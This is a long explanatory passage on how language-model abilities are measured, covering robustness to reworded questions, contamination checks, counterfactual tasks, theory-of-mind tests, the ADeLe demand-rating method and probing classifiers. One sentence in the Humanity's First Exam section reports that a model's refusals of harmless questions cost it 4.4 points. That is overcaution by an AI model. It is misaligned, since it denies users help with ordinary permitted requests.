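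Raising a model's observed accuracy to the fifth power overestimates, on average, its chance of getting five wordings right, because accuracy measured on a few wordings is a noisy estimate. The unbiased method is to calculate the chance that five of the tested wordings, drawn without repeats, are all ones the model got right. For a model that gets 7 of 10 wordings right, this gives 21/252, or 8%, while 0.7⁵ gives 16.8%.

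### Near-ties that reverse

Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, which covered factual questions, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and a filter discarded versions that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. Two other models then checked that the meaning had not changed. Each question had at least five valid wordings, and the median was between seven and ten, depending on the benchmark.

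Many questions were "brittle", meaning that the model answered them correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. For the median model, 55% of the questions were brittle in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 37% in MMLU, and 20 to 24% in the two mathematics benchmarks and the tool benchmark. Only 6% were brittle in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, most of which were too hard for the models in any wording.

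Some of this brittleness may come from faulty rewordings. Human annotators disagreed with the checking procedure on 2 to 3% of the pairs they examined. If 2% of the accepted rewordings had changed the meaning, about 18% of questions with ten rewordings would include at least one of them, though a changed meaning does not always change the answer. Because every model was tested on the same wordings, comparisons between models are more reliable than the share of questions counted as brittle for any one model.

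Outside SimpleQA, 118 pairs of models had mean accessibilities within two points of each other. In 53% of these pairs, one model was better on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Such reversals are expected when means are close. With two tries, for example, the two measures always add up to twice the mean accessibility (91 + 49 = 70 + 70 in the table), so models with equal means must rank in opposite orders unless they tie. The size of the differences is more informative. The models differed by more than two points on both measures in only 11 of the 118 pairs, but a few differences were large. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5, although their means were almost identical.

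The benchmark's own wording can also be unrepresentative. For the median model on TruthfulQA, 15.3% of the questions gave the opposite result in their original wording from the result in most of the wordings. A researcher who uses a model's errors to work out which ability it lacks would draw the wrong conclusion from such questions.

Model developers can miss changes for the same reason. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points. But 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% became less so, and the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, reasoning raised that share by more than it raised accuracy.

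### Wording or chance?

A model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question. To separate this from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each of 402 questions from three benchmarks, and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers disagreed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely disagree in correctness.

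Spreading five tries over five wordings, instead of repeating one wording five times, lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points and raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Evaluators who repeat one wording will therefore overestimate how consistently a model serves people who phrase things differently. However, a language model wrote the rewordings, and nobody knows how closely they match how real users vary their questions.

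### Humanity's First Exam

Most of the models in that study were small or no longer new. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 recent models, including the leading commercial ones, answered questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers at Google drew up a list of narrow abilities, such as counting objects or reversing a string of letters, from social media posts about language models' elementary mistakes. They wrote new questions, each meant to test one ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and if it was simple, familiar and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They then wrote variants of each of these seed questions by renaming things, reordering clauses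 or rearranging the picture, and kept only variants that at least one model also failed. Some variants have a different answer from the seed, so the exam includes mildly altered questions as well as reworded ones.

Four people attempted each seed, and the researchers dropped seeds that fewer than three of them solved. The final exam has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all. 58% of them include an image. Each model answered every question six times. The table shows the estimated chance of success on a single try, on four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries when a model attempts each question in a family four times.

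| Model | One try | Four tries, one question | 16 tries, one family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. The gap is wider on families mostly because a single failure in 16 tries fails the whole family. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall on families.

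The pattern of failures differs between models. If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed at random 2.2% of the time, it would have passed only 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4% because it kept failing the same few questions, like model B in the example. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions a model got wrong in all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

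Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail because they lack the underlying capability, since nearly all of them solved at least one question in every family at least once. That standard is generous, because a model that can count the mugs in one picture may be unable to count them in another where they overlap. Failing the same question six times out of six looks more like a limit of ability than an inconsistency. Failing one question in a family also only weakly predicted failing the others, so the four questions may have less in common than their shared label suggests.

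About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and Gemini 4 Carbon got 72% when it repeated the classification. The share is high partly because more than half of the questions include images. But additional reasoning also helped much less with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on families of mathematical and symbolic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision families only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

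These scores don't measure how often the models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to cause failures. They wrote the questions before the leading models in the study came out, so they didn't design them to defeat those models. However, they did use answers from some of the tested models to decide which questions to drop.

### Fresh copies of old questions

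In 8% of the wrong answers on the exam, the model had accepted a false premise or had solved the familiar version of a puzzle, missing the detail the researchers had changed. Errors like these suggest that the model was recalling answers rather than working them out. Evaluators can test for this more systematically by writing new questions that need the same method but have different answers. A model that has memorised the benchmark should do worse on the new questions.

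Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new word problems without help from a language model, and the researchers matched them to the originals in number of steps and size of answers. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, scored about the same on both sets. A lower score on the new problems is therefore unlikely to be due to greater difficulty.

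Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The drop also tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests memorisation. The scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination explained only part of its score.

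Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, produced variants automatically. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and new numbers hurt more than new names. In another test, the researchers added a clause that made no difference to the answer:

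> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average.

One question asks for a total number of kiwis and mentions that five of them are small, which doesn't affect the count. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such irrelevant clauses lowered every model's score, in one case by more than 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason in a formal sense.

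The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, using a statistical method that accounts for each original question sharing a template with its 50 variants. They found a statistically significant change in performance for only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Controlling for number size removed the effect in four of the eight. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, so its problem was probably arithmetic rather than reasoning.

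Some of the drops may still be real. With only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss a real drop of a few points, and eight of the 20 results were significant, when chance alone would produce one on average. Długosz and colleagues also did not examine the irrelevant clauses, which caused much larger drops. But small drops on 100 problems are not enough to support Mirzadeh and colleagues' general claim about language models.

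Rewording changed the scores of models from 2025 less. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) reworded 130 harder problems, from school competitions, while keeping the numbers and answers, for example by changing dog walkers to book collectors. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the rewordings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% and 96.4%. A single original problem is worth 0.8 points, so neither change means much. The largest drop among the 34 models, from 75.4% to 63.8%, was in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Many of the others lost between 1 and 6 points, drops that are hard to distinguish from noise in any one model.

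Kirtane and colleagues also ran some open models on GSM-Symbolic. Qwen3-14B scored 93.9% on the standard variants and 89.4% on those with two extra clauses that affect the answer. Since the extra clauses usually add steps, even a model that reasons well would probably score somewhat lower on them.

### Changing the rules

Changing the numbers in a question leaves the method the same, so a model could still succeed by following a familiar procedure without being able to adapt it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules, creating what they call counterfactual tasks. In one, the model adds two-digit numbers in an unusual base. In another, it works out what a program prints in a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In a third, it judges whether a chess opening is legal after the knights and bishops have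 swapped places.

A model might fail such a task because it overlooked the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a simpler question about each rule. For arithmetic, they asked for the number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number (the check) | 100% | 98% | 90% | 91% | 100% |
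| Addition, direct answer | 100% | 82% | 23% | 38% | 63% |
| Addition, step by step | 98% | 60% | 39% | 57% | 74% |
| Step by step, after 16 examples | 100% | 100% | 88% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted base 9 correctly but got most of the sums wrong. The other tasks gave similar results. For example, with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of programs in ordinary Python but 24.8% in the altered language.

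Some of the altered tasks may be harder as well as less familiar, and Wu and colleagues accept that they could not always match the difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit, for example, and a musician who has to name a note in an unfamiliar key may first recall the melody in the usual key and then transpose it. But adding in base 8 is about as hard as adding in base 9, and the table shows that GPT-4's direct answers were right 82% of the time in base 8 and 23% in base 9. Familiarity explains this difference far better than difficulty does, because base 8 is common in computing and base 9 is not.

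The results still don't show that GPT-4 had only memorised sums. It did much better than guessing in every base, and 16 worked examples raised its accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. Models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model, and that ordinary benchmark scores remain useful.

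All four models in that study date from 2023 or earlier. Yoon and colleagues ran a related test on newer models, using negated questions. Adding "not" rules out the original answer, but the models still often repeated it.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories. In one, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". To predict what she believes is inside, a child must set aside what he knows is there.

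*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers have tested language models with these stories. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony and other non-literal language.

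Kosinski's tasks had new details but a familiar structure. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the structure so that the false belief disappeared. In one version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and the label doesn't mislead her. GPT-3.5 often passed the original story and then gave the same answer to the altered one. This is strong evidence that it was matching the story to a known type, since the altered version is, if anything, easier for anyone who tracks what each character can see.

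What the model lacked is less clear. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which many of these errors went away when the prompt spelled out the physical implications. A model that succeeds once it reads that people can see through transparent plastic can evidently work out a belief from what somebody sees, but it had failed to infer that the bag's contents were visible.

Newer models do much better on the standard stories. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. The test measures the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let what they know affect their estimate of what someone else believes. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character had left the object, whether or not the story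 revealed the object's new location. GPT-4o gave that container 43% when the story did not reveal the new location and about 77% when it did. The original experiment dates from 2007, so GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of it.

Altered stories are therefore a better test, and the results for newer models are mixed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning before answering makes models more robust. On its modified tasks, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort received full marks on eight of 14 measures, half marks on three and no marks on the other three. In their reasoning, the models sometimes correctly identified a story as a classic false-belief test.

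*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) changed the task from predicting somebody's belief to planning actions that would give somebody a certain belief. The published differences between test-takers imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people in 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%. People have a theory of mind and still scored only 55%, so a score of 48% can't show that a model has none.

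A pass is equally hard to interpret. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internal components of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as it solved false-belief stories. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The model used the same components when reasoning about outdated photographs, which involve nobody's beliefs. Part of its success comes from a more general ability to distinguish two versions of the facts, though it may use additional mechanisms for beliefs.

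### When people fail too

People sometimes get altered questions wrong too, although critics of language models often assume they wouldn't. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led people and models to make similar errors. Inattention can't fully explain the human errors, because people who got a question wrong were far more likely to get it wrong again when it was repeated later. Anyone who takes such errors as proof that a model only matches patterns would therefore have to conclude the same about people.

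Some of the human mistakes on Humanity's First Exam also look like the mistakes models make. When a question was about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. People answered the final exam's questions correctly 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models did better than that on single tries. People made the most errors in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but they were very good at counting objects, a task the models were not very good at.

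People are not perfectly consistent when the wording changes, either. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on questions about values, people agreed with themselves across paraphrases about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. Perfect consistency is a flaw in a model meant to simulate survey respondents.

Altered questions are also easy to write badly. When Kelly and colleagues audited the 251 families that had passed their human test, they threw out 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a variant that had changed the task. In one family that survived, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three questions together accounted for 11. When nearly every model fails one version, researchers should examine that version first, because it may contain a real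 difficulty that the others lack or a fault that the auditors missed. In some puzzle tests, models failed because of how the test was set up.

The most useful control is to give people both the original and the altered questions, and compare their drop in accuracy with the models'. Wu and colleagues did not test people on their counterfactual tasks. They expected that people might also do worse under time pressure, but could adapt to the new rules given enough time to think. Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the seed questions, once each, so nobody knows how many of the 136 families a person would get right all 16 times.

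## Rating each question for the abilities it demands

An altered question may be harder than the original as well as less familiar, so a drop in accuracy is difficult to interpret. One remedy is to rate every question for how much of each ability it requires. Evaluators can then compare questions from different tests on the same scales, and describe a model by the level of each ability at which it begins to fail.

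Zhou and colleagues built such a system, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. They wrote a rubric for each of 18 scales, and GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate the demand level of 16,108 existing benchmark items from 0 to 5 on every scale. The researchers then tested 15 language models on the items and compared the results with the demand levels.

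### The scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language (11) | Attention and search, comprehension, expression, forming concepts and abstractions, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences, applied sciences, everyday knowledge |
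| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Volume, atypicality |

Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. A sheet of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten answers are right, takes no more skill at arithmetic than a single addition, but a model that gets 95% of such sums right will pass only about 60% of the sheets. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and is meant to show where a model might answer from memory. GPT-4o rates it from the item's text, without access to any model's training data. Unguessability is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing (75% with four options).

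Each rubric describes six levels and gives three example items for each level. GPT-4o receives one rubric and one item at a time, reasons step by step, and then gives a whole-number rating. For example, it rated a question about a 58-year-old man 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

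The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including olympiad mathematics, law-school admission tests and medical calculations. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored below 75%. They dropped items that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or having a wrong answer in the key, and items on which two language models disagreed when grading an answer. These two filters removed about 27% of the original items.

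The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 could solve a level 2 item, one in 100 a level 3 item, and one in 10,000 a level 5 item. Not all of the researchers' own examples fit this rule. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test, a classic false-belief test, might be level 4 for modelling other minds, which would mean that only about one person in 1,000 can pass it, but most school-age children do. A model's level on one scale is therefore hard to compare with its level on another, though comparing two models on the same scale is safer.

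### Checking the ratings

Five authors of the paper checked a sample of 50 items for each scale, or 900 in total. Three of them rated each item independently. If their ratings differed by two or more levels, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating.

Agreement between this consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index called r_WG, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give. A value above 0.7 usually counts as good, but the index is lenient. On a six-level scale, two ratings one level apart score 0.83, so GPT-4o could average 0.86 and still often differ from the consensus by one level.

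The human raters agreed with one another slightly less before their discussion (0.83), partly because some items were beyond their expertise. Other people might agree even less, since these raters were the authors and already knew what the rubrics were meant to capture.

Some of the disagreements were large. The human raters gave one biology question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for applied sciences, while GPT-4o gave it a 4. They may have disagreed about whether the topic belongs to medicine rather than about how hard it is.

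Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with other models. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human consensus (0.83) was almost as high as GPT-4o's, and its ratings were about as useful for predicting models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.74. Changing the order of the options in 200 multiple-choice items had little effect on GPT-4o's ratings.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings might have reflected which items were difficult for it. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences between its ratings and the human ratings barely correlated, on average, with whether it failed the item.

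### From ratings to an ability

To estimate a model's knowledge of natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items rated at least as high for natural sciences as for any other demand. For example, they keep an item rated 3 for natural sciences if its other ratings are all 3 or lower. They drop it if it is also rated 5 for logical reasoning, because a model's failure on it might have little to do with science.

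They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of item response theory:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(*s*(*l* − θ)))

Here *l* is the demand level, *s* is how steeply success falls as the level rises, and θ is again the model's ability. An ability of 4 means the model solves about half of the items at level 4.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 items that met the condition for natural sciences, and the fitted curve gave it an ability of 4.3. Of these items, 699 were at level 5. If a test designer included 500 copies of each level 5 item, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 and the fitted curve would stay the same.

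Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of items at level 3, 60% at level 4 and 40% at level 5. With 100 items at each level, its average is 60%. With 1,000 items at level 5 instead of 100, the average falls to 45%. The model's ability is about 4.5 in both cases, because its success rate still passes 50% about halfway between levels 4 and 5.

The ability estimate stays the same only if the added items resemble those already at that level. Level 5 means "5 or above", so adding much harder items would lower both the success rate there and the estimated ability. In one check, the researchers removed most of the items whose ratings closely matched those of many others. The remaining 6,179 items gave nearly the same ability estimates, though the mix of levels had not changed much either.

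Repeating this for all 18 scales gives a model's ability profile. Each estimate uses only that model's own answers, so testing more models does not change it. This avoids a weakness of factor analysis and item response theory.

### What benchmarks demand

The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures before anyone runs a model on it. Zhou and colleagues look for two properties: a benchmark should have items at many levels of the ability it is meant to measure (sensitivity) and demand little of other abilities (specificity).

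Many benchmarks either fail to isolate the ability they are meant to measure or cover too narrow a range of difficulty. One test, based on a civil service examination, is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also require considerable use of most other abilities. The questions in TimeQA, which tests reasoning about time, are too similar in difficulty to distinguish models well. Most benchmarks in the collection are rated 0 for modelling other minds and for spatial reasoning.

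The ADeLe Team scored 14 of the benchmarks for validity. Each score matches the number of abilities that the benchmark is both claimed and found to measure, divided by the number that it is either claimed or found to measure. SciBench, a set of college science problems, scored highest at 40%. OmniMath, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, scored 33%, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scored 17%. Nine of the 14 scored 0%, including the civil service examination and TimeQA.

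The civil service test scored 0% even though its items require logical reasoning, because a benchmark loses points for every ability it measures that its designers did not mention. The scores are stronger evidence that benchmarks are poorly named than that they are useless.

Demand levels can also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models reason. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason scored close to 100% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could cite the GSM8K score as proof that the model reasons, or the score on the hard olympiad problems as proof that it doesn't. The ratings for logical and quantitative reasoning are mostly around level 3 in the easy half and level 4 in the hard half. The model's ability lies around these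 levels, where a small increase in demand causes a large drop in success.

RIMO, another set of olympiad problems, has one part that asks for a number and another that asks for a proof. Models score lower on the proofs, and RIMO's creators attributed this to weak mathematical reasoning. But according to the ratings, both parts demand similar reasoning, while the proofs require much more skill in expression and somewhat more in comprehension. The two parts are also graded differently. A model could therefore do worse on the proofs without being any worse at mathematics.

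### Size, reasoning and distillation

Six of the 15 models came from OpenAI, five were Llama models from Meta, and four were small models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made these four by distillation, which means it trained them on the answers of a larger model, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size, with the large models scoring highest on the knowledge scales and the small distilled models scoring low. Models trained to reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains, but the smaller distilled models did poorly at spatial reasoning. In both the Llama and distilled families, the largest model scored little higher than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

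These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000, so some of the gain may come from the higher limit. The distilled models also started from Qwen models, so they differ from Llama in more than their training to reason.

The gain in modelling other minds is the most surprising and the least supported, since it rests on only about 300 items. One of these is a multiple-choice logic question about a celebrity who will make gossip spread faster by denying it. Both GPT-4o and the human raters gave it 5 for modelling other minds. If many of the items are like this, the reasoning models may have improved because they are better at logic rather than because they understand people better.

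Still, the profiles are evidence for at least two abilities, broadly knowledge and reasoning, because some models beat others at reasoning but lose to them on knowledge. They do not show that there are 18. The ADeLe Team similarly argues that statistical studies finding only one to three factors are hard to reconcile with how uneven models' abilities are.

### Predicting single answers

Demand levels can also predict whether a model will answer an item correctly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the probability of a correct answer from the item's 18 ratings and its unguessability. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training took about four seconds per model.

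They compared it with two methods that use the question's text. One was a random forest given the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model tested. They also tried smaller sets of ratings, and a single rating from asking GPT-4o how difficult the question was.

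The table shows each method's AUROC (called AUC earlier, in the discussion of skill profiles), which measures how reliably the method ranks items a model got right above items it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
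|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ratings and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On tasks represented in the training data, predictions based on the full set of ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama model's at distinguishing successes from failures. They were better when the researchers held back whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The text-based methods had presumably learned which topics and phrasings went with failure in the training data, and this helped less on new tasks and benchmarks.

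Probabilities predicted from the ratings were also closer to actual success rates than the fine-tuned Llama model's. The average gap was 1 percentage point versus 4 on known tasks, and 4 versus 12 on new benchmarks.

On new benchmarks, a single rating of difficulty slightly outperformed the fine-tuned Llama model and came within five points of the full set of ratings. General difficulty therefore accounts for much of what carries over to an unfamiliar test, and separate abilities add a smaller amount. Six ratings were also nearly as good as the full set on new benchmarks: unguessability, knowing what one knows, formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information.

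Volume, atypicality and unguessability together predicted models' success on known tasks with a score of 0.74, without any rating of thinking or knowledge. So the length, familiarity and format of existing benchmark items account for a good deal of that success. A benchmark designer who wants to measure reasoning has to control all three.

### The 88% figure

Microsoft's blog post *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is almost certainly the AUROC, because the research paper reports an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the Llama model, but no accuracy for the predictions.

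Accuracy would be the share of items for which the method correctly predicted success or failure. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items correctly, so a method that always predicted success would be 71% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would give every item the same score. A method that gave a 0.9 probability of success to every item GPT-4o got right and 0.8 to every item it got wrong would have a perfect AUROC of 1. It would still be only 71% accurate if every probability above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success.

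The 0.882 also applies to new items from tasks the method had already seen. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. The drop was larger for all the reasoning models. The AUROC for o1, for example, fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

### Overlapping scales and offsetting strengths

Many items that demand a lot of one ability also demand a lot of another. Ratings for abstraction correlated above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales. The rule for selecting items only partly deals with this, because it allows ties. An item rated 4 for both abstraction and logical reasoning counts towards both estimates, so a model that fails it because of weak abstraction will also appear weaker at logic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the particular combinations of demands in their collection.

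Ratings on some scales also had little connection with success. When spatial reasoning was an item's highest demand or tied for it, models did not fail more often as the rating rose. On the other 17 scales they did, though the link was weak for social sciences, everyday knowledge and modelling other minds. A model's estimated level of spatial reasoning therefore means little until the collection has better items for it.

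It is also unclear whether a strong ability can make up for a weak one. For example, a model might have levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and an item might demand levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure because the model's second ability is two levels too low. Applying the logistic formula to each difference gives chances of success of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The arithmetic mean of these chances is 67%, which predicts success, while the lowest chance predicts failure. The geometric mean, which low values pull down more, is 52%.

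When the researchers tested this kind of calculation on the real profiles, the ordinary average gave an AUROC of 0.741, the geometric mean 0.738, and a compromise between them 0.757. These results are too close to show much about how far strengths offset weaknesses.

They are also lower than the random forest's 0.84. Microsoft describes the predictions as comparisons between a model's ability profile and a question's demands, but the random forest learns directly from the ratings and the model's earlier answers, without using the profile. Its success is therefore good evidence that the ratings are informative, but only indirect evidence that the 18 ability estimates are right.

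### The choice of abilities

Zhou and colleagues took their list of abilities largely from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and left out those that don't apply to text, such as hearing. They wanted the abilities to have names that people would understand. But a language model's strengths may not fit these categories, and a list chosen beforehand can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to include.

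Two other classifications predicted success much less well, each reaching an AUROC of 0.66 on known tasks. One is Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into levels from remembering facts to evaluating arguments. The other sorts tasks into six types, such as summarising and finding information. Both are weak baselines, because they are much less detailed and each did worse than the single rating of difficulty.

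The ADeLe Team says that the initial list of abilities matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts. That defence is reasonable when the goal is prediction, but it is less helpful for explaining failures, since two lists might predict equally well but lead researchers to attribute the same failure to different abilities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a different list in 2025 and has experts assign levels to AI systems instead of calculating them from test results.

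### Models at the top of the scale

The most accurate model in the study, o1, dates from December 2024 and answered 84% of the items correctly. It succeeded on many items at level 5, and some of its estimated abilities were above 5, although the scale has no separate ratings above that level. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half of the weight. For a model that passes nearly every item, the assumption largely determines the estimate. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the existing items are of little use for measuring how far their abilities extend.

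The researchers propose a second rubric that would divide the items now rated 5 into levels from 5 to 10 and above. This would leave the existing ratings unchanged, but it would need many more hard items and people able to check the ratings. The human raters already found some of the current items beyond their expertise.

ADeLe's developers ran all of these tests themselves. The rubrics and rated items are public, and the developers ask other researchers to apply the rubrics to new benchmarks and share results for individual items on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The most useful independent test would use raters who did not help write the rubrics, and would predict current models' answers on benchmarks the developers did not choose.

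## Reading abilities from a model's internal activity

All the tests described so far, including those that assign demand levels to questions, use a model's answers or probabilities as evidence. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes before it answers. Each layer turns every word of the input into a long list of numbers, called a vector. A probing classifier uses these vectors to predict a property of the word or sentence.

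### Training a probing classifier

Researchers probe for part of speech more often than for any other property. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) gives the example "The Met is closing soon". A reader can tell from "The" and "is" that "Met" is a noun here, although "met" is usually a verb. The classifier receives only the vector for "Met", so a correct answer suggests that the language model has already added information from the neighbouring words to that vector.

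The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled each word's part of speech. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection, has 45 labels.
2. Run the sentences through the language model and record the vector for each word at a chosen layer. The model's weights stay frozen, so it learns nothing from the sentences.
3. Train the classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
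4. Test the classifier on sentences that were not in its training data.

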